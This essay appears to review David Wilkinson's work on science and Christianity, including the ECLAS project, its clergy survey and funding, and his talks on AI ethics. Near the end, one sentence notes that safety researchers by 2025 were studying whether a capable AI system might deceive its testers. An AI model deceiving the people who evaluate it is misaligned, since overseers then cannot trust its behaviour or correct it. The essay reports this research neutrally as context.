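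Reviewers of the 2020 book mostly sided with Wilkinson and Hutchings. Ford (2021), in *God, Stephen Hawking and the Multiverse*, thought Hawking had strayed into a different academic discipline and was out of touch with it. In Solas' review of the same title, the mathematician Mark McCartney admired the ending, where Wilkinson and Hutchings say that Christians and atheists "are not seeking to explain the same universe", because only the Christian's universe includes the miracles of Jesus. It is a neat ending but not a strong argument, because Christians and atheists live in the same universe and disagree about what has happened in it.

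### Hawking's warnings about the future

Wilkinson turned to Hawking's predictions in *What the Future Holds for the Universe and Us?* (2025), an article for the religion and science journal *Zygon*. It is one of a set of papers that grew out of a 2019 symposium in Jerusalem, as Priest, Wilkinson and Meyers explain in *Theology and Philosophy Engage the New Cosmology*. The article opens with an evening of television about the end of the world, which Channel 4 happened to broadcast on the day between Good Friday and Easter.

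Hawking had warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a warning that the Evangelical Alliance's *Stephen Hawking and hope for the future* recalled when he died in 2018. Wilkinson mentions AI several times, usually in lists of dangers alongside viruses and nuclear war, but he never discusses Hawking's warning, how dangerous AI might be, or what anyone should do about it. He does quote Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal, who thought Hawking's fame gave too much weight to his comments on subjects outside his expertise, such as intelligent machines.

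Wilkinson argues that scientists have described the danger of climate change clearly for three decades, yet people and governments have still not changed enough. He attributes this to selfishness, or what Christians call sin. He adds that nobody can prevent the heat death of the universe, and concludes that science cannot be humanity's ultimate saviour. Few people who want cleaner energy expect it to prevent this, so his argument has little bearing on the dangers of this century. Hawking concluded that there is no heaven because there is no God, and Wilkinson agrees that hope for a life to come depends entirely on God.

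### If someone else is out there

Wilkinson has written about aliens since *Alone in the Universe?* (1997), a popular book that also covered *The X-Files*. In 2013 Oxford University Press published his more scholarly *Science, Religion, and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Astronomers have been listening for alien signals since 1960. Wilkinson asks how likely they are to hear one, and what it would mean for Christians if they did.

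Thomas Paine had written in the 1790s that anyone who believed in both Christianity and other inhabited worlds had "thought but little of either". Wilkinson replies that Christian thinkers were often among the keenest supporters of the idea, because they expected a generous God to create life widely. The science makes him more doubtful. Our galaxy has about 100 billion stars, but life has to start and then become intelligent, and "It is a long way to proceed from archaea to an accountant". (Archaea are single-celled organisms.)

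Wilkinson is also impressed by the physicist Enrico Fermi's 1950 question, "Where is everybody?" The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so travellers moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, which leaves time for a thousand such journeys. Wilkinson concludes that we may be the only intelligent beings in this galaxy, but he wants the search for others to continue.

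A signal from extraterrestrial intelligence would trouble anyone who thinks that human beings matter because they are the cleverest creatures in the universe. Wilkinson bases their worth instead on the Bible's statement that God made them in his own image, which he takes to be about their relationship with God, according to the reviewer CPHurst (*The Message of Creation*, 2010). God could have such a relationship with other beings too, just as parents can love a second child without loving the first any less. This account protects human worth but not the uniqueness Wilkinson claimed in a 2009 essay, where he wrote of our "unique conscious intimacy with God". He might have to give up that claim if a signal came.

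The role of Jesus is harder to explain if there is life elsewhere, since Christians believe that God became human once, on one planet. In the 1950s the astrophysicist E. A. Milne argued that once was enough for the whole universe, and suggested that radio could carry the news to other worlds. The theologian E. L. Mascall replied that God might also become incarnate among other species. Wilkinson goes through the main options and expects any other beings to be "good, fallen, and looking for grace". He is guessing from a single example, humanity, as Hawking did when he said that we need only look at ourselves to see why we might not want to meet aliens.

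Crichton Miller (2013), in *Christianity and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence*, called the book "a brave riposte to Paine" but thought it split into a scientific half and a Christian half. She also complained that Wilkinson spent too long on UFOs and ignored the other major religions. He could answer that aliens pose a special problem for Christians because of Jesus, and she agrees that Christians would have the most rethinking to do. But the book has "religion" in its title, and a Muslim or Hindu reader would find little about their own. CERN Courier's *Science, Religion, and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2014) found the book captivating, but warned casual readers that nearly every paragraph had at least one reference.

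### The Force and its reviewers

*The Power of the Force*, Wilkinson's light-hearted book on the *Star Wars* films, came out in January 2000. He asked why the films affected people more deeply than other fantasies, so much that some said they based their ideas of right and wrong on them, according to World of Books. He answered that George Lucas had used the great themes of myth and religion, including hope, evil and redemption. Darth Vader, for instance, turns back to good because his son refuses to give up on him.

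Wilkinson said the book got good reviews in the secular press and bad ones in the Christian press. He told Times Higher Education that Christians often feel they must treat popular culture "extremely critically", whereas he had written sympathetically. He saw this attitude as another form of the conflict model, with Christians this time keeping their distance. He said people were spiritually hungry but found the church irrelevant.

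Wilkinson was explaining his own bad reviews, and Christian reviewers could have had a better reason for them. The Force is an impersonal energy with a light side and a dark side, while the Christian God is personal and wholly good. Someone could love the Star Wars films without coming any closer to Christianity. Wilkinson might point to the part Bob Dylan's songs played in his own conversion, but those songs were about Jesus, unlike George Lucas's films.

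In 2007 Wilkinson published *God, the Universe and Everything*, a book with 42 days of readings on faith and popular culture. In his 2020 article *Pop science and pop theology*, he argued that *Star Wars* and *The Simpsons* could remind scientists and theologians of the importance of people, imagination and story.

### Reading Genesis

*The Message of Creation* (2002) upset some Christians more seriously. Wilkinson works through twenty biblical passages, beginning with the first chapter of Genesis, which he takes to be about "the 'who' of creation". He argues that its writer was answering the creation stories of Israel's neighbours, and that whether God took seven days or billions of years is an important question but not the central one. He follows the biblical scholar Gordon Wenham in calling the story of Adam and Eve "proto-historical", meaning that an inspired author used imagination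 to explain the present human condition through an event in the distant past. He also allows that Noah's flood may have been local.

Andy McIntosh, a creationist and professor of thermodynamics, called this treatment of Genesis "both disturbing and dangerous" in *Liberalism in Evangelical Garb* (2004). He argued that Jesus and Paul both referred to Adam as a real person, and that Paul blamed Adam's sin for human death. Wilkinson had answered that Adam and Eve could be real people in a highly stylised story, and that many New Testament scholars think Paul's argument works without a historical Adam.

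McIntosh also asked where a reader should stop if the early chapters of Genesis are not history. Wilkinson had raised the question himself and answered that the Bible contains many kinds of writing, including parables, and that readers should take each passage on its merits. McIntosh objected, reasonably, that this was no answer. Readers can usually tell when Jesus is telling a parable, but the story of Adam is not labelled as one. Because Wilkinson insists that the resurrection is history, he needs some way to tell which passages are historical. He could say that the Gospels, unlike the creation stories, were written within about a lifetime of the events they describe. McIntosh's own position is much weaker, because he praised a geology that starts from a worldwide flood, and the rocks show that no such flood happened.

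CPHurst, another conservative, also disagreed with Wilkinson about the days but accepted that they were not the chapter's main point. The middle of the book disappointed him more, because he thought Wilkinson did too little there with some of the Bible's richest passages.

In 2009, two hundred years after Darwin's birth, Barton and Wilkinson edited *Reading Genesis After Darwin*, a collection of thirteen essays. One contributor, John Rogerson, shows that commentators disagreed about Genesis before Darwin as well as after. Wilkinson's chapter covers attempts to make Genesis match the science and recommends reading it mainly as literature. A literary reading avoids a conflict with biology but leaves open what God did. Paffenroth (2010), in *Thirteen Essays on Evolution and Creationism in Modern Debates*, named Wilkinson's chapter as one of the three best. But he thought the volume had surprisingly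 little to do with Darwin, and that several contributors, including Wilkinson, repeated familiar advice about wonder and humility without developing it.

### What God does

Wilkinson took up that question in *When I Pray What Does God Do* (2015) and in *How Does God Act in the World?* (2025), which began as four lectures. The second seems to be his latest book as of 2026. According to Johnson's *Book review* (2025), Wilkinson thinks many theologians still argue as if Newton's physics had never been superseded. On that view, the universe runs like a clock, and its present state fixes everything that follows.

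Quantum theory gives only probabilities for some events, such as when a radioactive atom will decay. Chaos theory describes systems like the weather, in which a tiny difference δ₀ grows after a time *t* to roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast it grows. If the difference doubles every two days, it is about 33,000 times larger after a month. Some theologians have therefore suggested that God chooses the outcomes of quantum events and lets chaos magnify them, so that he can change the weather without breaking a law of physics.

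The idea has problems. The equations of chaos theory are deterministic, so the weather is determined even though we cannot predict it. If God chose quantum outcomes freely, physicists might notice that the probabilities were wrong, and if he kept to the probabilities, he would have less room to act. The idea also comes close to the god of the gaps. In a 2023 article, Wilkinson called the world of modern physics more "subtle and supple" to God's action than the clockwork universe. But in the 2025 book he warns against building theology on physics, finds no perfect model, and says that "How?" matters less than "Why?".

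Wilkinson is more critical of models that give God too little to do. In process theology, God persuades but never compels, and he objects that such a God could only watch the universe run down. The theologian Maurice Wiles held that God sustains the world without acting at particular moments. Wilkinson asks why God would sustain a process that ends in futility.

Johnson, a Cambridge college chaplain, liked that the book gives "no easy answers". Someone praying for a sick child may be less patient, and will want to know whether God is likely to act. If God can act, there is also the question of why he so often doesn't, which a theory of quantum events would not help answer. So Wilkinson is right that "How?" is not the most pressing question, but this also makes modern physics less important to his case. Newton's laws never ruled out miracles anyway, since they only describe what happens when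 nothing outside the system interferes.

Wilkinson relies on historical evidence for the resurrection, the miracle that matters most to him. In the *Zygon* article he compares it to the Big Bang, because both are one-off events that investigators have to reconstruct from the evidence they left. But anyone with the right equipment can still measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang, whereas the evidence for the resurrection is a small set of ancient texts, nearly all by believers.

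## Bringing church leaders to science, and speaking on artificial intelligence

Wilkinson's books mostly reach people who already want to read about science and faith. Through Equipping Christian Leadership in an Age of Science (ECLAS), he has tried to reach bishops and clergy who would rather leave science to someone else. He founded the project with Tom McLeish, a physicist and Anglican lay reader, because they thought that the idea that science and religion conflict persisted in public life and that church leaders were nervous about discussing science. Wilkinson has also spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), mainly through ECLAS.

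### The project and its money

ECLAS began in 2013 with a two-year pilot funded by the John Templeton Foundation. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the full launch in 2015, and Allchurches Trust funded an extension in 2019, according to the Church of England (2020). The Templeton Religion Trust then gave £3,470,908 for the three years from January 2020. Durham University's *ECLAS science faith project secures 6m grant* (2023) announced the largest grant, £6.2 million from the John Templeton Foundation for five years from April 2023. The last two grants total almost £9.7 million, a very large sum for a theology project.

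The three Templeton charities all go back to Sir John Templeton, an investor and Presbyterian who wanted people to apply scientific methods to religious questions. Templeton Religion Trust's *Science is a Gift from God* says that ECLAS grew out of the conviction in its title. The project therefore aims to change minds as well as study them, and it assumes that science and Christianity are compatible. Wilkinson led it while he was principal of St John's and has been its full-time director since September 2023. The University of York and the Church of England are partners. His fellow leaders have included Richard Cheetham, then Bishop of Kingston, and Kathryn Pritchard, a priest on the Church of England's public affairs staff.

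The work has five strands. Conferences bring senior leaders of any denomination together with scientists, and the trust reported that more than 130 leaders had attended. Wilkinson says these are not "biology for beginners". They have discussed fracking, for example, on which both church leaders and scientists disagreed. Scientists in Congregations gives local churches money for lectures, plays and science festivals, and Science for Seminaries pays theological colleges to include science in their ordinary courses. The other two strands are research on what church leaders think about science and policy advice for the Church of England.

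Under the current grant, the John Templeton Foundation expects five in-person and ten online conferences, 24 awards to British congregations, and eight awards to British seminaries. There are also pilot schemes in Black-majority churches and with Taizé, an ecumenical community in France.

The grant also took ECLAS abroad. In January 2024 Durham University announced four research hubs, at St Paul's University in Limuru, Kenya; Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland; United Theological College in Bangalore, India; and Singapore Bible College. Wilkinson explained the choices to Youngman in *How science and faith meet, by the astrophysicist theologian*. Poland offered a Roman Catholic setting and Singapore several religions in a small space, while churches in Kenya and India were already dealing with the effects of climate change on crops and villages. He said the aim was not to export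 a British model. In Limuru a group of nurses asked him how clinicians should deal with questions about demonic possession, a subject British clergy seldom raise at science conferences. The hubs' subjects include AI, climate change and distrust of science.

ECLAS also has a more formal link to the worldwide Anglican church, as a partner of the Anglican Communion Science Commission, which was launched in 2022. Rees Green reported that the partnership had given the Communion's office a theological researcher, Muthuraj Swamy.

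### What the clergy said

*Building Enthusiasm and Overcoming Fear* (Reid and Wilkinson, 2021) is the main published account of the project's research. Lydia Reid did the fieldwork and wrote most of the article, and Wilkinson added a closing reflection. Between 2015 and 2018 the team surveyed 1,100 British clergy, and Reid interviewed 20 senior church leaders. She later interviewed 12 people who train Church of England clergy.

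Clergy who dislike science tend not to fill in surveys about it. To reach them, the team handed out about 900 of the questionnaires over lunch or coffee at diocesan clergy days, most of which had nothing to do with science. It also offered a raffle prize of £2,000 for a church of the winner's choice. This was a sensible way to reduce the bias, but it produced a mostly Anglican sample. Of the 1,100 respondents, 921 were from the Church of England, about 12 per cent of its clergy, while only 46 were Methodists and nine were Catholics.

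In the survey, 91 per cent said they talked about science, most often about climate change, evolution and the origin of the universe. In the previous year, 85 per cent had read about science, looked something up or watched a programme on it. Clergy with a scientist among their family or close friends were a little less likely than the rest to think that the money spent on sending a spacecraft to a comet should have gone on clean water (32 per cent against 39 per cent). This may be because knowing a scientist makes people warmer towards science, or because people who like science make friends with scientists.

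Reid then asked how science and Christianity are related, offering Ian Barbour's four categories. Of the clergy, 51 per cent chose integration, 45 per cent dialogue, 0.4 per cent independence and 0.2 per cent conflict, or about two people. Wilkinson rejects integration, the most common choice. But the labels may not mean much, because when Reid asked people to explain their answers, the explanations often did not match the category, and some who had not chosen conflict still used the word.

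The senior leaders were less cheerful when Reid asked whether they would discuss science and Christianity on local radio. "I'd run a mile!" said one bishop. They were afraid of looking ignorant, and of producers who wanted a fight. Another bishop declined to be interviewed by Reid because he had been educated in a world of "two cultures", the phrase C. P. Snow used to criticise the separation of science from the humanities. A quarter of those who agreed to an interview had a background in science, so bishops in general are probably more nervous than those she interviewed.

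For the interviews with educators, Reid left the word "science" out of her invitation and advertised the subject as "ministerial training in a modern world", and recruitment became easier. Several educators described training that treated new students as blank slates, whatever they had done before. One remembered finding this "slightly humiliating". Another described a microbiologist who was used to settling questions by repeating an experiment and was exasperated to find that authorities in theology disagree.

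In his reflection, Wilkinson argued that colleges should stop confining science to an optional course for enthusiasts. He wanted it taught in church history, ethics and biblical studies, with scientists in the classroom, including some who think that religion and science conflict. He also thought that bishops who were visibly afraid of science made their clergy less confident. These suggestions are reasonable, but the survey did not test them, and it could not show whether ECLAS's conferences had made anyone less afraid of science. Wilkinson says he measures success by whether the look in church leaders' eyes changes from fear to joy.

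He also criticised clergy who say that science answers "how" questions and religion answers "why" questions. He called this an "avoidance strategy" because it lets them avoid difficult scientific questions about their beliefs. This is a good criticism, but it also applies to some of his own work. His kettle example separates mechanism from purpose, and his 2025 book on how God acts says that "Why?" matters more than "How?". He can answer that he goes further by asking for historical evidence of the resurrection, but a reader who knew only the kettle example would still learn the division he warns clergy against.

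### AI as a subject for bishops

AI entered the project as a conference topic alongside cosmology, genetics and neuroscience. Early in 2017 a group of Christian leaders visited robotics laboratories at Durham and discussed with the researchers what might come next. Church Times' *Bishops identify benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* (2017) quotes Cheetham speaking for ECLAS and does not mention Wilkinson. Cheetham called AI "an enormously powerful tool" that could do good or harm. He asked how giving old people robot carers would change society's view of them, and what it meant to be made in God's image if human beings had more and more in common with machines. According to the same article, Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, was joining a House of Lords committee on AI.

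The 2019 extension paid for a year of preparatory work on AI, technology and clergy training. The 12 interviews with educators were part of this phase, although Reid and Wilkinson report almost nothing the educators said about AI itself. When the next grant arrived in 2020, the organisers hoped that up to half of those training for ordination would eventually have sessions on subjects such as AI.

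Wilkinson's best-known appearance at an AI event was by robot, at a meeting on AI and ethics that ECLAS held on Wednesday 3 November at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence. *Androids, AI, and Archbishops*, the report by St John's College, Durham, gives no year, but 2021 is the only year since ECLAS began in which 3 November fell on a Wednesday. Justin Welby, then archbishop, attended with Anglican and Roman Catholic bishops, senior Methodists and Church of England policy advisers. They discussed the future of work as machines take over more of it, racial bias in AI, and responsible regulation.

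From his office in Durham, some 250 miles away, Wilkinson used his laptop to steer a telepresence robot around the room. Such robots relay the user's face and voice from a mobile stand. This one came from Robotics for Good, a company that University of Nottingham professor Praminda Caleb-Solly had helped found, and was part of a session on robots that assist people. Caleb-Solly hoped that similar machines could support people who want to keep living at home, or let those who must avoid infection visit a museum.

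He much preferred the robot to a video call. On Zoom he saw a flat picture that someone else had framed, but with the robot he could go up to people, choose whom to look at and get a sense of the room. He called this "a much more incarnational way of interacting". Ministers often describe work they do by being present among people as incarnational, a reference to God becoming human in Jesus. The remark also fits his 2004 argument that intelligence needs a body that acts in the world.

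The remark makes a fair comparison with Zoom, but its theology is somewhat overstated, because in the incarnation God took on flesh that could be hurt, while Wilkinson's body was safe in Durham. Nobody could have shaken his hand or given him a cup of tea. We also learn little from the remark about his view of AI, because a person was controlling the robot.

### Six claims about creativity

His fullest treatment of present-day AI is a talk he gave with Pritchard in March 2025 at the Forum of Churches Together in England, a national gathering of representatives from many denominations. The public record of the talk is a set of slides, *AI: Theological Foundations*. The slides carry both names and do not show who said what, so the ideas are credited here to both speakers. The slides are also very brief, so the links drawn here between them are partly inference.

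An early slide shows Pieter Bruegel's 1563 painting of the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start to build a tower up to heaven and make a name for themselves. God sees what they might be able to do while united, so he confuses their speech, and they scatter. The slides give the story two headings, science as saviour and science as a source of power and division. The first suits it well, since the builders expect their engineering to make them secure. The second fits more loosely, because the division comes from God rather than from the tower.

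The first of the six claims is that creativity is God's gift. This extends to AI what Wilkinson has long said about science. It rules out treating the technology as evil in itself, but it does not help anyone decide which systems to build.

The second claim is that creativity belongs to work, play and rest. Later in the talk he lists "emphasis on productivity" among the dangers, and the two points are probably connected. If people are meant to create for pleasure as well as pay, a machine that increases output could still leave them worse off.

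Third, God gives creativity in community. The slides express hope for new kinds of collaboration with AI, but also concern that it could come between people in their everyday dealings.

For the fourth claim, that creativity involves risk, the slide quotes an unnamed author who concedes that AI might "overturn the current geopolitical order" but argues that banning new technologies is risky too, because "technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable". This is the weakest argument in the talk. Hardly anyone proposes to ban new technology in general. A government could delay the most powerful AI systems, or require tests before their release, while its scientists kept improving vaccines and batteries. Whether the delay was worth it would depend on how dangerous those systems were, which the quotation does not address.

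Fifth, creativity exists in a fallen world, one that human sin has damaged. The next slide has another unattributed sentence: anyone who wants to transform a social system must address "both its spirituality and its outer forms". The same sentence appears at the top of openDemocracy's *Transforming the powers*, an article about the American biblical scholar Walter Wink. Wink taught that institutions have an inner character of their own, which can outlast and overrule the people in them. The article illustrates this with a passage from *The Grapes of Wrath* in which every man in a bank hates what the bank does, and the bank does it anyway. The idea applies easily to AI. On this view, better-behaved individuals would not be enough, because engineers at competing companies may all wish that everyone would slow down while none of the companies does.

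The sixth claim is that people should see creativity in the light of new creation, the subject of Wilkinson's second thesis. If God means to transform the world rather than discard it, what people make may have lasting value, but technology cannot bring about the transformation by itself. The sequence ends with the phrase "Hopeful realists".

The phrase describes an attitude, so someone could be a hopeful realist whether they thought an AI catastrophe likely or almost impossible. In Wilkinson's theology, the hope depends on God and would survive even the end of humanity, so it doesn't indicate how well he expects AI to turn out.

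### Benefits, dangers and biased data

The second half of the talk asks whether AI leaves people "Empowered and/or Overpowered". Under empowerment, Pritchard and Wilkinson list research, education, connecting the world, medical and humanitarian work, collaborative creativity and "challenging the economic status quo". Under the risk of being overpowered, they list technology that outpaces regulation, an international arms race, existential risk, the emphasis on productivity, AI's growing part in social life, democracy, reliance on advanced technology, the amplification of cultural bias, and a gap between haves and have-nots that affects work, women and racial representation.

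Existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, gets two words in the list, between the arms race and productivity. The speakers may have said more aloud. But a list of this kind gives its items equal weight, and extinction is graver than over-reliance on a technology, which people can correct later.

The talk had opened with a remark by John Giannandrea, who was in charge of AI at Google when he made it. He said that "the real safety question, if you want to call it that," is that systems given biased data will be biased. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots* reported the remark as a reason to worry less about superintelligent machines. It dates from about the autumn of 2017, since *Google Aritificial Intelligence chief claims biased algorithms are a big danger*, a blog post of 18 October (kenthink7, 2017),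 places it at a "recent" conference.

The quotation was more than seven years old when Pritchard and Wilkinson used it, and the debate had moved a long way. In 2023, when the British government was planning an international conference on AI regulation, the Bishop of Oxford's briefing for his diocese attributed the plan partly to warnings from leading figures in the technology industry. By 2025 safety researchers were also studying whether a capable system might deceive its testers or help someone make a weapon, and cleaner data would not solve either problem. Bias remains a real harm, and an especially natural concern for churches that speak up for the poor, but few specialists would now call it *the* safety question. The slides do not show whether the speakers agreed with Giannandrea or quoted him to go further, though their own list of dangers is much wider than his remark.

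On the last slide, the speakers suggest that the church pay attention to where the technology is going, stand up for justice, talk to people who develop it, and perhaps use it differently from everyone else. They also recommend resisting "tech determinism", the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. This conflicts with the earlier quotation about stagnant societies, which makes continued development sound almost compulsory. The speakers could sensibly reconcile the two by saying that people cannot safely stop inventing but can choose what to invent, though that leaves open who should choose.

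### Since the talk

Wilkinson seems to have added little on AI since. The two columns on his author page at Premier Christianity are about the Artemis II mission and McLeish, who died in 2023. *Science, Religion, and the Human Future*, which he wrote with four others, does deal with AI. Oxford University Press published it online in December 2025 and in print the next month. But Kohlt (2025), one of his co-authors, describes the research on AI as her own. She studied how religious language about AI, the pandemic and the environment can backfire, and how admirers treat scientists and technology leaders as saints. According to her, the book also rejects the idea that science explains "how" and religion "why", so Wilkinson is now co-author of a longer case against that division.

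Wilkinson appears to have published no estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe and no assessment of any method of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He also does not seem to have proposed a law or policy on AI. The slides imply that regulation should catch up with the technology, but do not specify what it should require.

In June 2026 Sarah Mullally, Welby's successor as Archbishop of Canterbury, led a House of Lords debate on AI (Anglican Communion News Service, *Archbishop of Canterbury leads House of Lords debate on the human impact*, 2026). She spoke about young people's jobs and the danger that relying on AI would weaken critical thinking and creativity, and said that people must develop the technology "at a human pace". Like Pritchard and Wilkinson, she treated creativity as something God gives to human beings. She went further than they had in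 one respect, since developing AI at a human pace would presumably mean slowing down.
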